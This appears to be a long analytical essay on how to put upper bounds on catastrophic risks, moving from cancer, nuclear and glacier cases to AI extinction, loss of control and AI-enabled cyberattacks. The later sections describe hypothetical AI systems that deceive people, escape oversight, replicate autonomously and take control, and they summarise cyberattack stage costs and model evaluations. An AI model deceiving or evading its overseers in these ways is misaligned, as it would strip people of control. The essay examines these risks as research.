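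A preprint of *A Strategy for Bounding Attributable Risk* put smoking's share of lung cancer deaths at 70–95%, radon's at 2–21% and asbestos's at 1–5%, and allowed about 1.3% for cancers that would arise without any exposure. It concluded that all other environmental causes together accounted for at most 3.2%. It then used this limit to check a projection by two associations of air-quality officials, equivalent to 1,787 cancers a year from diesel exhaust. A cap of 3% allowed about 4,700 deaths, so the projection fell within the limit.

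The total alone limits everything else to 27% of deaths, because the three known causes account for 73% at the bottom of their ranges. To lower that limit to 3.2%, Ha-Duong and colleagues needed further rules for dividing up deaths that might have more than one cause. These rules in effect assume that the three known causes are not all near the bottom of their ranges at once.

The epidemiologist Sander Greenland criticized the result in the same issue of the journal, in *Bounding Analysis as an Inadequately Specified Methodology* (2004). He asked why the lower figure for smoking was 70% and not 67% or 75%, and suspected a fondness for round numbers. He also rejected the assumption that exposures to smoke, radon and asbestos are independent, because unhealthy habits, homes and jobs tend to go together. If another study attributed more than 3.2% of deaths to the minor causes, he argued, the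 mistake could just as well be in the bound. The choice of smoking estimate is a serious problem for the 3.2% figure, since moving it by three points shifts about as many deaths as the whole cap allows. The cruder cap is proportionally less sensitive to the smoking estimate, and would be 30% with 67% for smoking or 22% with 75%.

Without such a count to work from, physicists in the 1940s relied on the conservation of energy when they asked whether a nuclear explosion could set fire to the atmosphere. They feared that nitrogen nuclei in the heated air would fuse and release energy, heating the air around them until the reaction spread across the planet. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes a 1946 report in which three Manhattan Project scientists concluded that this was unlikely "whatever the temperature" of the heated air. The reaction can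 spread only if each newly heated region gains more energy than it loses, but hot electrons radiate energy away, and air is so transparent that the radiation escapes.

Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other at such temperatures, so the three scientists assumed that the nuclei would react about as often as their size allowed. That rate was roughly 16 times the highest that physicists had measured for some related reactions. The scientists made the more dangerous assumption wherever they were unsure, and the energy losses still exceeded the gains. The margin shrank at extreme temperatures, but only bombs much larger than any then planned could reach them. At that scale, collisions between electrons and light would remove more energy. The scientists still thought further work was highly desirable, because the argument was complex and lacked good experimental foundations.

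The bound has held. Bombs became far more powerful, up to the 50 megatons the Soviet Union tested in 1961, according to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*, and the atmosphere did not ignite. But Tegmark and Bostrom's point applies here too, since nobody would be around to report the opposite result. The argument's deliberately pessimistic assumptions are therefore better evidence that it was sound than human survival is.

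Glaciologists have used similar accounting for ice. By 2008, some research had suggested that the sea could rise by several metres before 2100. Pfeffer, Harper and O'Neel (2008), in *Kinematic Constraints on Glacier Contributions to 21st-Century Sea-Level Rise*, asked how fast glaciers would have to move for that to happen. They first supposed that Greenland alone raised the sea by 2 metres. On current trends, surface melting would supply less than 4% of the water, so nearly all the rest would have to reach the sea as ice, through outlets whose beds lie below sea level. Bedrock limits the size of these outlets, which have a combined cross-section of about 170 square kilometres.

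Dividing the volume of ice by the area of the outlets and the time available gives the speed required. The ice would have to average 49 kilometres a year through every outlet, starting immediately and continuing until 2100. The average at the time was 1.23 kilometres a year. Pfeffer and colleagues then made the target easier to reach by assuming ten times as much melting and counting all 290 square kilometres of Greenland's outlets, including those blocked by rock sills. The ice would still need to average 26.8 kilometres a year, 22 times the average at the time. The fastest Greenland glacier they cite had reached 14.6 kilometres a year. A surging glacier elsewhere had reached a rate of 38.3 kilometres a year, but such speeds last only hours or days.

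They built one global scenario from high values that they considered reasonable, and it gave a sea-level rise of 2.0 metres. Two scenarios with more moderate values gave about 0.8 metres. In the abstract they call anything above 2 metres "physically untenable", but in the paper they are more cautious. They don't prove that ice is physically unable to keep up the required speeds, and they describe the scenarios as "not true limiting cases". They also assume that the huge ice shelves holding back much of West Antarctica's ice will survive the century. The size of Greenland's outlets is close to a hard constraint, but the speed limit is softer because it is based on what glaciers have done so far.

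Three years later, Pfeffer (2011), in *Land ice and sea level rise*, reviewed the extrapolation methods that researchers had adopted instead of full numerical models. He found that they gave only partial constraints and relied on assumptions that were "not always clearly expressed". The 2-metre limit can't be confirmed before 2100. If it proves too low, the cause seems more likely to be a collapsing ice shelf than all of Greenland's outlet glaciers flowing 40 times faster.

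The fourth case shows how an incomplete list can ruin a calculation even when the physics is well understood. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Ord and colleagues give the predicted yield as 4–8 megatons, but the actual yield was 15. The fuel was a lithium compound, and Brookings reports that 40% of its lithium was the isotope lithium-6. The designers' model left out a reaction involving another isotope, lithium-7, which supplied most of the explosion's energy. Generous assumptions about the reactions a model includes, like those in the 1946 report, don't reliably protect against errors from a reaction it leaves out.

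According to Kunkle and Ristvet's official history, *Castle Bravo* (2013), the designers gave the test's leaders two figures eleven days beforehand: a most probable yield, which proved far too low, and a much higher upper limit for safety planning, which was about equal to the actual yield. William Ogle, who commanded the scientific group, had already ordered aircraft to keep a distance suited to more than 15 megatons. Kunkle and Ristvet think this may have prevented deaths in the explosion itself. Popular accounts often say that the test exceeded the top of the predicted range. The website Nuclear Weapon Archive, for example, describes the yield as almost double the estimated maximum. Kunkle and Ristvet's account is more convincing because they cite the original messages.

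The planners' assumptions about fallout failed instead. An earlier test of 10.4 megatons had left puzzlingly little radioactive debris on nearby islands. Partly for that reason, and partly to save money, the planners decided not to evacuate the neighbouring atolls before Bravo. The debris fell from the upper atmosphere much sooner than they expected, and about 665 islanders received excessive doses of radiation. Kunkle and Ristvet argue that the islands would have been contaminated even at the predicted yield, because a later test of about 7 megatons produced a cloud of similar height and width. The planners had allowed a wide margin for the yield, but they based their fallout expectations largely on one earlier test.

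### When someone is looking for the gap

The more reliable parts of these bounds rest on totals that people had counted or that physics conserves, such as deaths, energy and ice. The systems were also fairly stable. Air behaves today as it did in 1946, and bedrock hardly moves in a century. None of the systems contained anyone trying to get round the limit.

AI threat scenarios usually lack all three. There is no count of AI-enabled catastrophes to divide among their causes, and skill and software are not conserved, because a person who copies a model or learns a technique takes nothing away from anyone else. Some physical inputs, such as computer chips, can be counted, so they are a better basis for a bound. Conditions are also rarely stable, since AI systems and the defences against them can change within months. Finally, these scenarios usually involve an adversary, who may be a criminal,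 a state or, in some cases, the AI system itself.

An unknown flaw is more dangerous when an adversary is looking for it. Suppose a museum has 100 windows, and one has a broken latch that the guards don't know about. A storm that pushes hard against one window at random has a 1% chance of getting in, but a burglar who can quietly try them all will get in almost every time. In the formula for flawed arguments, an adversary raises P(X given not A). If that probability rises from one in a thousand to one in two in the earlier example, and the chance of a flaw stays at one in a thousand, the total rises from one in a million to one in 2,000.

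Unlike floodwater, adversaries also adapt to what defenders do. Suppose that ten burglars try the museum's door each year and ten try the roof, and that half of each group succeed, so there are ten thefts. If a stronger door makes the door group switch to the roof, and they succeed as often there as the others, there will still be ten thefts, not the five an analyst might expect.

For the same reason, past records are less useful for predicting adversaries than for predicting glaciers. A museum may have gone ten years without a break-in because it is secure, or only because no capable burglar has tried.

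Adversaries still have limits. Searching for a way around a constraint takes time, a failed attempt can set off an alarm, and an adversary who knows one reliable method may never look for another. Defenders can search too. Ord and colleagues recommend that one team try to assess a risk objectively while a second team of devil's advocates tries to demonstrate it, and that the teams repeatedly criticize each other's work. This should reduce the chance of a flaw in the assessment, though a search that finds nothing may have been too short.

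The safest bounds against an adversary allow for the worst choice the adversary could make. The 1946 argument covered every temperature, so a saboteur who could heat the air to any level would have gained nothing, provided the physics was right. The limit on glacier speeds is based only on the fastest movement observed so far, but it hardly needs more protection because ice is not an adversary. A limit on attackers based on the fastest that any group has worked so far could fail, because attackers may find a quicker method.

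## Necessary conditions: could AI cause human extinction?

In May 2025, Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, researchers at the US research organisation RAND, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, in which they asked whether AI could kill every human being. It is still the clearest public attempt to bound an AI threat by its constraints. Vermeer (2025), who had proposed the project, described it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*.

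The team began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity". They were inclined to believe it because they thought people were too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. One counterexample would refute the hypothesis, so they looked for one in three domains commonly associated with existential risk: nuclear war, disease and climate change. A catastrophe that left any survivors would not count, however terrible it was. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, and set aside whether it would try.

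Trying to refute your own hypothesis is good practice, but this one is worded so that failing to refute it would tell us little. A scenario with a one in ten chance of killing everyone would hardly be conclusive, yet most people would want to know about it. Whether a search finds a conclusive scenario also depends on how good the searchers are at imagining them.

### What the team found

The team reached a different conclusion for each of the three domains. For nuclear war, it found "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction" (report quoted in The Sociable, *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, 2025). A nuclear war would be catastrophic, but some people would survive and could rebuild.

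The team considered a deliberately engineered pandemic a plausible extinction threat but could not say whether it was a likely one. The main obstacle they identified was that some communities would isolate themselves, and an AI would have to reach those too.

The report concludes that an AI that only sped up ordinary global warming would not cause extinction, because people would move to wherever they could still live. A deliberate and far more extreme alteration of the climate could, in principle, leave nowhere habitable. The report calls this scenario "a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but finds it unclear what AI would contribute to it.

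One domain supported the hypothesis, one was inconclusive and one came close to refuting it. Vermeer concludes that extinction would be very hard for an AI to cause, but not impossible. That is a fair summary, and it expresses more concern than the article's subtitle, according to which a little maths will show that it "wouldn't be that easy".

From the three cases the team drew four things that an AI would need:

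- the objective of causing human extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they help it and don't notice what it is doing
- the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it

An AI would need the last of these because society would collapse well before everyone died, and killing the remaining people would take further action. The team concluded that an AI lacking any one of the four could not cause human extinction.

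If that is right, the chance of extinction by AI can be no higher than the chance of the least likely requirement. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that any AI will be able to run without human maintainers by 2050 would have to put the chance of extinction by AI by that date at 10% or less, whatever they think about deception or motives. The RAND team did not assign probabilities, so readers must supply their own. Vermeer mentions that forecasters often put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0 and 10%, and doubts that such figures help policymakers. The team's finding is compatible with every number in that range.

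The team set aside whether an AI would try to kill everyone, but having that objective is one of the four requirements. Anyone who wants to use that requirement to cap the risk has to answer that question themselves.

### Numbers and dispersal

The size of the human population strongly limits severity. With about eight billion people alive, a catastrophe that killed 99.99% of them would leave some 800,000. Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. Ordinary intuitions about disasters don't help much here, because an event could kill ten times as many people as any past disaster and still leave billions alive.

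Dispersal is less dependable because it protects people against only some kinds of harm. It works well against anything that strikes particular places, which explains the result in the nuclear case. It does little against a change that affects the whole planet at once, and it only delays an adversary that can look for survivors. The constraints in the study depend on each other here, because dispersal forces the AI to take follow-up action, and the AI must survive without human help to do so. If an AI could survive that way, isolated communities would be much less safe than they appear in the analysis.

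The limit also weakens once a catastrophe has begun. According to the passages in The Sociable, the report acknowledges that a small surviving population would be far more vulnerable to later shocks, so the risk of extinction could be high even if enough people survived to recover. Eight billion people with hospitals, harvests and governments can survive a shock that would kill everyone in a few scattered settlements. A bound based on today's population therefore applies only to the first shock and has to be recalculated for each later one.

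Even so, the constraint is much closer to a hard limit than most obstacles in AI threat models, since nobody has to maintain it and no software update can remove it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, agree with RAND that claims of extinction carry a special burden of proof. Showing that an AI could wreck the global economy, or even bring down most governments, does not show that it could kill people who depend on neither. Anyone arguing that AI could cause extinction has to explain why intervention, adaptation and survival would all fail.

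### Three domains

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, published a critique of the RAND study the following month. It complained, among other things, that the researchers had given no reason why a future AI would confine itself to nuclear weapons, disease and climate. In its view, they had tried to predict the plans of something much cleverer than themselves, which is an unreliable method.

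A reader replied that even a very intelligent AI would have a limited set of tools, and that the natural way to refute RAND would be to name a strategy it had missed. But anyone with a convincing plan for killing everyone would have strong reasons not to publish it, so the absence of published counterexamples is weaker evidence for RAND's view than it would be in most disputes.

Arguing that the list will grow is easier than predicting what will be on it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that very rapid technological progress could produce new weapons and other destructive technologies, raising the risk of global catastrophe, including extinction. The three domains were chosen in 2025 because people already worried about them, so they can't cover inventions that don't exist yet, and missing a single route can make a bound false.

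The team examined each domain separately, but The Sociable reports that they also wrote that a capable adversary might well use several methods together. A finding that one method alone would not kill everyone may not hold for a combination. Suppose two catastrophes each kill 99% of the people exposed to them. If they strike independently, one person in 10,000 survives, or about 800,000 people, which is still not extinction. But this calculation assumes that the second catastrophe is no more likely to reach survivors of the first than anyone else, and an adversary would choose one that did reach them.

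The four requirements were meant to avoid these problems by applying to every route to extinction, listed or not. But the team identified them by studying three cases, so applying them to a fourth case requires an argument that each one is necessary in general.

### The four requirements

Sienicki and Sienicki are wary of any such list. In their framework, no single property of an AI system is necessary on every path to catastrophe, and anyone who claims otherwise has to justify the claim for each path. For example, a single action can have lasting effects even if the system then stops running, and a system with no direct access to machinery can still act through people who follow its advice. RAND's requirements do better on this test than a generic list of AI capabilities would, but none passes without qualification.

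**The objective.** The RAND team argued that extinction could not happen by accident in any of their three domains, because each would take sustained and concealed effort against people trying to survive. The argument is convincing for those domains but less so in general. Sailors and settlers drove the dodo to extinction without intending to, and many people who worry about AI imagine something similar, in which systems pursue other aims and gradually leave no room for us. An expert contributor to the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026) expects that disempowerment and extinction could come quickly, through a rogue AI, or more gradually. The gradual version does not obviously require an AI that wants everyone dead, but its defenders still need to explain why the last few thousand people would die, which is the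 step that RAND thought required intent.

The objective could also come from a person using the AI. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) divides experts' fears into people turning AI into a weapon and people losing control of it. In the first case, a person supplies the motive. The report's conclusion allows for this, since it refers to "an actor" who intentionally seeks extinction. A cap on the risk based on how often AI systems develop murderous goals would therefore miss part of it.

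**Physical control.** Of the four conditions, this is the hardest to dispute in its broadest form, because software that never affects the physical world can't kill anyone. But an AI could meet the requirement through machines or through people, and RAND's discussion of disease accepts either human assistance or generally capable robots. The Observatory thought that hiring people, perhaps with stolen money, would be easier. Even a reader who otherwise defended RAND thought it had overestimated how much robots would still have to improve. The bound should use the chance that an AI gets physical help from any source, which is higher than the chance that it gets help from robots.

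**Persuasion and deception.** Persuasion seems to be as much a substitute for physical capability as an addition to it. An AI with enough machines of its own might not need human helpers, and one that people had willingly put in charge of the relevant systems would have less need to trick anyone into helping. In The Sociable's list of the report's requirements for each domain, persuasion is not a separate item for disease. Multiplying the probabilities of persuasion and physical capability as if they were separate requirements would count the same requirement twice.

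This requirement is also the least reassuring in practice. Vermeer notes that developers have already observed AI systems with some capacity for scheming and deception, so a lack of that capacity is probably not what limits the danger today.

The need to operate without people looks like the binding constraint in the near term. Power stations, data centres and chip factories need workers, and according to the report, if enough people died, the infrastructure AI depends on "would almost certainly shut down". An AI that killed the people who maintain it too early would stop working before it had caused human extinction.

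The requirement has two gaps, though. First, it applies only where the AI has to act after the collapse. If the AI's first action set off a process that continued by itself, the harm would still unfold even if the AI stopped working. The report's list for the climate scenario leaves out survival without people, which suggests that the four conditions are not all needed in every domain the team studied. Second, an AI that depended on human workers could keep them alive until it had replaced them, so the constraint might delay extinction without preventing it. The length of the delay depends largely on progress in robotics.

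Even if all four requirements are necessary for extinction, a failed attempt could still do great damage. An AI that could not survive without human maintainers would fail if it tried to kill everyone, but it might kill billions of people in the process.

The conditions are also likely to be met together. A system good enough at planning and engineering to run its own power supply would probably be good at deceiving people and taking over machinery as well. The objective is the one condition that greater capability doesn't obviously bring with it, and opinions about it differ enormously. Vermeer thinks it plausible that someone could create an AI that meets all four conditions, "perhaps even unintentionally". If so, the list is more useful for deciding what to monitor than for arguing that extinction is unlikely.

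Vermeer recommends cutting nuclear arsenals, restricting the most dangerous chemicals and improving the detection of pandemics. These measures would make extinction harder for any actor, human or artificial, to cause, and they make sense even to someone who thinks the AI scenario is far-fetched. He also argues against halting AI development, because people value its benefits and should not give them up to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe. That may be right, but the study can't support it, because the answer could depend on whether the risk is one in a million or one in twenty.

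### Losing control without dying out

The Observatory mainly objected that RAND had studied extinction rather than an AI taking control. People who seize power rarely kill everyone they want to rule. In May 1940 German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly 0.01% of a Dutch population of nine million, and the country surrendered. An AI might likewise take control by showing its strength, spreading false beliefs and paying people to do what it needs. Once in control, it could cause human extinction by any means and at any pace, if that were its goal.

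Forcing people to submit does take far less than killing them all, but the percentage shouldn't be taken too seriously. The German army had already invaded the Netherlands, and Britain suffered much heavier bombing over the following year without surrendering.

One reader accused the Observatory of changing the question, arguing that RAND had deliberately considered only ways of causing extinction and that losing control of an AI would not make nuclear weapons any better at killing everyone. The reply in the discussion was that an AI that already ruled a population would face no deadline and little resistance, so the obstacles RAND had identified would matter much less.

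Both have a point. If the Observatory means that losing control would be a disaster in itself, it has changed the subject, though to one that many people would consider just as important. If it means that losing control is a route to extinction, that route falls squarely within RAND's question. Its probability is:

P(extinction by this route) = P(AI takes control) × P(extinction given that AI has control)

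Dispersal and isolation would do little to lower the second factor if the AI had centuries to work with. The requirement that the AI aim for extinction would still lower it, because an AI in control might have no reason to kill anyone. Someone who is unsure about the AI's motives can say only that the chance of extinction by this route is no higher than the chance of a takeover, which RAND's study did not estimate. RAND's later *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* describes the risk of AI escaping human oversight as increasingly plausible, and cites warning signs such as deception and autonomous replication in advanced models.

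Disputes like this one are common. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used language models to break down 209 conclusions about existential risk expressed by guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. The optimists and pessimists seldom disagreed about present facts or whether extinction would be bad, but mostly about what causes what and what will happen. For example, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy disagreed about, among other things, how fast AI will advance and whether people could recover from its failures. Podcast guests are not a representative sample, but the argument over RAND's study is similar. Nobody in it denies that eight billion people are hard to kill, but they disagree about whether an AI could take control first, and how much the difficulty would matter after that.

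### How the endpoint changes the bound

Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish three outcomes that people often conflate when they talk about AI eliminating humanity. Extinction means no humans are left alive. Irreversible collapse means people survive but permanently lose the capacity to rebuild a viable civilisation. Permanent disempowerment means people have lost any meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and any realistic way to regain it, even if they are numerous and well fed.

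For each outcome, the two researchers trace possible pathways and ask which barriers would have to fail. When an AI system acts against its designers' intentions, the barriers might be technical alignment (making the system pursue the goals people intended), evaluation, containment, governance, intervention after problems begin, and finally survival and recovery. Some of these barriers are absent from other pathways. For example, alignment with the user's wishes does not stop a terrorist from misusing a system that does as it is told. Several barriers may also fail together because they rely on the same institutions or communications network, so having many barriers does not necessarily make people safe.

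They offer no estimates, but they do set out how the probabilities fit together. Let C be a civilisation-scale catastrophe involving AI, and E any of the three permanent outcomes:

P(E) = P(C) × P(E given C) + P(E without C)

The last term, which is easy to forget, covers cases where no disaster happens. For example, people might hand over one decision after another to AI, each for a sensible reason, until they can no longer take back control.

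The estimated risk depends heavily on the choice of endpoint, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening. If it happens, it has a 2% chance of causing extinction and a 30% chance of causing at least one of the three outcomes. Suppose also that there is a 3% chance of permanent disempowerment without a catastrophe, and no chance of extinction without one. The risk of extinction is then 0.2%, while the risk of any permanent outcome is 6%, with 3% from catastrophes and 3% from disempowerment without one. An analyst who capped the risk of extinction at 0.2% would be correct, but that cap would leave out nearly all of the risk of a permanent outcome.

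Extinction is one of the three outcomes, so anything that limits the total also limits extinction, but a limit on extinction does not limit the other two. Expert opinion is hard to compare with RAND's finding for the same reason. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, in which just over half gave a probability of at least 10% to a loss of control over AI causing extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". A researcher could give that answer while agreeing with RAND about every obstacle to extinction.

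Some obstacles to human extinction would do little to stop an AI from disempowering people. Living far apart protects a species from dying out, but it does little to protect its control over banks, armies and communications, which are concentrated in relatively few places. An AI that needs human maintainers has a reason to keep people alive, which makes extinction less likely but does nothing to prevent disempowerment. People may also come to depend on the AI. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that an organisation can keep the legal right and the physical means to switch a system off and still be unable to do it, because it has no other way to run an essential service.

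Disempowerment requires less than RAND's list in other respects too. No one has to intend it, and a system that people have chosen to rely on doesn't have to deceive them or be able to keep running without them. It does need some influence over important decisions, but people may grant it that. The most important constraints are therefore political and organisational. People need to keep the skills to do without the system and the ability to challenge its decisions. These safeguards last only as long as someone maintains them.

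Broadening the endpoint beyond extinction makes it much harder to define and observe. Extinction means that no humans are alive, but defining disempowerment requires value judgements about how much influence counts as meaningful, and whose. Two analysts could disagree about the probability of disempowerment only because they define it differently. Permanence is also hard to establish, because a society that has not recovered after a century may recover in the next. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore insist that a claim of irreversible loss needs an explanation of what rules out recovery.

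They suggest studying smaller steps that researchers can observe, such as how often people detect a specified dangerous behaviour in time, and how often intervention then works. These measurements would not give a probability of extinction or disempowerment, and results from today's systems may not apply to later ones. But the measurements could replace some of the guesses about individual barriers with evidence.

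## Bottlenecks: which steps limit cyberattacks

RAND's researchers looked for conditions without which AI could not cause extinction. That approach is less useful for cyberattacks, because criminals carry them out every day and so have already met every necessary condition. The main limit on the number of attacks is the time, money, skill and effort they take. Analysts therefore look for bottlenecks, the steps that take an unusually large amount of any of these.

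A step can be necessary without being a bottleneck. A museum burglar has to travel to the museum, but the bus fare stops hardly anyone. A vault door that takes six hours to drill through is a bottleneck, even though a burglar who finds the key can avoid drilling. Theft is still possible, but each attempt takes longer, which discourages some burglars and limits how many vaults the others can open in a year.

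A bottleneck can justify an upper bound on the number of attacks, but only for a given budget. A gang with $1 million a year can afford ten attacks at $100,000 each. If AI halves the cost of an attack, the gang can afford twenty. The total across all gangs could more than double, because some that couldn't afford any attacks before may now start.

### What each stage costs

Google DeepMind built a test of AI models around this idea. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) argue that the main cyber risk from advanced AI is that it could drastically cut the cost of attack stages that used to be expensive. They want to track the cost of a basket of attacks, which they compare to how statisticians measure inflation by tracking the price of a basket of goods.

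The researchers analysed more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, from over 20 countries, along with records of past breaches, and chose seven typical kinds of attack, including phishing and malware. They then look for the costly stages in each kind, assemble tests of whether an AI model can do the work of those stages, and estimate how much the model would save an attacker.

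To find the costly stages, the researchers asked ten of Google's own security experts to estimate what each stage of thirteen major attacks since 2010 would cost a typical Google security specialist working without AI. The experts gave their estimates in days of work and direct expenses. The researchers valued the work at $500,000 a year and called any stage that made up at least 10% of the total cost a bottleneck.

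| Stage | What the attacker does | Attacks where it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | Prepares the tools | 9 | 36% |
| Reconnaissance | Studies the target | 7 | 19% |
| Actions on objectives | Does what the attack was for | 5 | 18% |
| Exploitation | Makes use of a weakness | 4 | 10% |
| Delivery | Gets the tools to the target | 4 | 8% |
| Command and control | Directs the tools from outside | 3 | 6% |
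| Installation | Secures a lasting foothold | 2 | 3% |

The 10% threshold for a bottleneck is low. If seven stages cost the same, each would take about 14% of the total, and all seven would count as bottlenecks. A single case can also distort the averages. The 2020 SolarWinds espionage campaign raised the average cost of the last stage from $16,500 to $525,000. And because the team chose attacks with an exceptionally high impact, the figures show what such attacks cost, but not the stages at which unsuccessful attackers fail.

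Still, the shares imply a limit on how many more attacks AI could make affordable. If AI made weaponization free and changed nothing else, an average attack would still cost 64% as much as before, so the same budget would pay for about 1.6 times as many attacks. If reconnaissance were also free, it would pay for about 2.2 times as many. A tenfold increase would require AI to make nearly every stage cheaper. But this limit applies only to attackers who could already carry out all seven stages. A model that prepares the tools may make an attack possible and affordable for someone who could never have prepared them, and we can't tell from a survey about skilled Google staff how many such people there are.

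The team then gave 50 challenges to Gemini 2.0 Flash, an experimental Google model. It solved 11, including 4 of the 28 medium ones and 1 of the 12 hard ones. It did best on challenges about avoiding detection (40% solved) and worst on those about exploiting weaknesses (6%). Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa (2025) concluded in *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI* that models of the time were unlikely, in isolation, to give attackers breakthrough capabilities. They also noted that other tests often neglected the stages in which an attacker hides and keeps access.

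These results are success rates, and estimating an attacker's savings from them is the least developed part of the framework. A model that solves 40% of the challenges for a stage might save an attacker most of that stage's cost if a person can quickly finish the rest, or almost none if every failure alerts the defenders.

These scores are now out of date, and the DeepMind team's 2025 conclusion no longer describes the leading models. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models on a simulated company network where a complete attack takes 32 steps. According to figures collected in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o, from August 2024, averaged 1.7 steps. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 11 in November 2025, with ten times the computing budget. No model completed the whole attack before 2026. Of two models released in April 2026, OpenAI's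 GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10 attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 6 of 10, up from 3 of 10 in an earlier evaluation. Performance kept rising with the computing budget without levelling off, so even these results are better read as a minimum. However, a simulated network is easier to attack than a real company with alert staff.

### From cheaper stages to damage

Anterola and colleagues try to estimate the damage such capabilities could cause. They want a common measure because AI companies define their cyber thresholds differently. OpenAI's "High" level covers a model that "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", while Google DeepMind's threshold refers to additional expected harm. The February 2026 version of Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold.

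Their model treats each kind of attack separately:

expected yearly harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

In one estimate, low-skilled attackers are assumed to make 80 million attempts at account theft a year without AI, with a 10% chance of success and $10,000 of harm per success, which comes to $80 billion. If AI adds 20% more attempts, and these succeed 12% of the time, the extra harm is 16 million × 12% × $10,000, or $19.2 billion.

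They repeat this for ten kinds of attack, using a model as capable as Mythos Preview that anyone can reach through a public interface:

| Kind of attack | Yearly harm without AI | Added by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Low-skill account theft and malware | $120 billion | $26.4 billion |
| Business fraud and ransomware against small firms | $140 billion | $23.3 billion |
| Ransomware and data theft against large firms | $150 billion | $18.0 billion |
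| Attacks on well-defended organisations and software suppliers | $60 billion | $0.2 billion |
| Attacks on critical infrastructure and national-scale targets | $30 billion | about $0.01 billion |
| **Total** | **$500 billion** | **$67.9 billion** |

They call the $67.9 billion an upper bound because it counts what attackers gain from AI and sets defenders' gains to zero, although the same skills help defenders find and repair weaknesses. They think most of the overestimate is in the top two rows, which supply 73% of the added harm, because defenders already use AI widely against common fraud and malware. If defensive AI cancelled half of the harm in those rows, the total would fall to $43.1 billion. If it cancelled all of that harm, the total would fall to $18.25 billion.

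Anterola and colleagues also explain why the figure might be too low. They base the number of extra attempts on the number of attacks today, which people carry out at human speed. If AI systems ran whole attacks by themselves, one criminal could launch far more attempts than the model allows. The model also holds the harm per successful attack fixed.

The formula also omits the help AI could give existing criminals. It counts added harm only from extra attempts and assumes that the attempts criminals would have made anyway succeed as often as before. If those attempts instead succeeded as often as the extra ones, account theft alone would cause another $16 billion of harm a year. Across the six kinds of attack in the first three rows, the increase would be $96.5 billion, more than the original total. The gross figure is therefore an upper bound only if AI does little for the people who already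 commit most cybercrime, which seems unlikely.

The inputs are also uncertain. The $500 billion comes from a separate estimate with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and every other dollar figure scales with it. Anterola and colleagues chose the numbers for the ten kinds of attack to add up to that total. They acknowledge that the dominance of the top two rows is a modelling choice, so the location of the slack is partly a modelling choice too. Their belief that defensive AI is mature in those rows is a judgement that isn't based on any measurement.

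Multiplying the estimated probabilities for each stage of an attack on a large firm, to illustrate how success depends on every stage, gives 8.4%. The headline total instead uses the 60% that Mythos Preview achieved on the simulated network. Some of the gap must come from the setting, since the stage estimates describe ransomware attacks on smaller firms and the simulation had a different goal. But a sevenfold difference between two estimates of the same quantity is a reason not to derive a tight bound by multiplying guessed probabilities.

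The model does support the cruder conclusion that public access to such an AI model adds billions of dollars of harm a year. Even the bottom of the confidence interval is $13.6 billion, well above the $1 billion that California's law uses to define a catastrophe. The comparison is loose because the law refers to a single incident, while most of the modelled harm comes from millions of small ones. For the same reason, the total is a poor guide to the worst attacks. The figures in the bottom two rows are tiny because Anterola and colleagues assume that AI mostly draws less skilled people into attempting such attacks, and that at least 99% of those attempts fail. Bounding the risk of a catastrophe requires a bound on those two rows, where the model's estimates depend on that one assumption.

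They also calculate that, to bring the added harm below $1 billion, a company would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what a public interface allows. They treat this as a target for auditors to check and don't claim that any existing safeguard meets it.

### Twice as many flaws

Records of software vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker could use, offer a rough test of which step limits attackers. Finding a new flaw used to take experts months, and with AI it takes much less effort. Exploitation should therefore have risen sharply if finding flaws was the main bottleneck, and much less if a later step was.

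The security company VulnCheck counted 100,222 newly published vulnerabilities in 2026 by 13 November, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). Another tracker counted 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to people using AI to search for flaws. It also found that the share attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4%, or 1,363 flaws so far in 2026.

If the total number of flaws doubles from 50,000 to 100,000 and attackers still exploit 1.4% of them, the number they exploit also doubles, from 700 to 1,400.

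VulnCheck's earlier reports show that the share had fallen before it levelled off. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) puts it at 2.7% in the second half of 2023 and 1.4% in the first half of 2026. For 2025, *State of Exploitation 2026* (VulnCheck, 2026) gives 884 newly exploited flaws, about 1.8% of that year's published total. If VulnCheck counted both years the same way, the number of exploited flaws rose by 54%, with almost seven weeks of 2026 left, while the number of published flaws rose by 108%.

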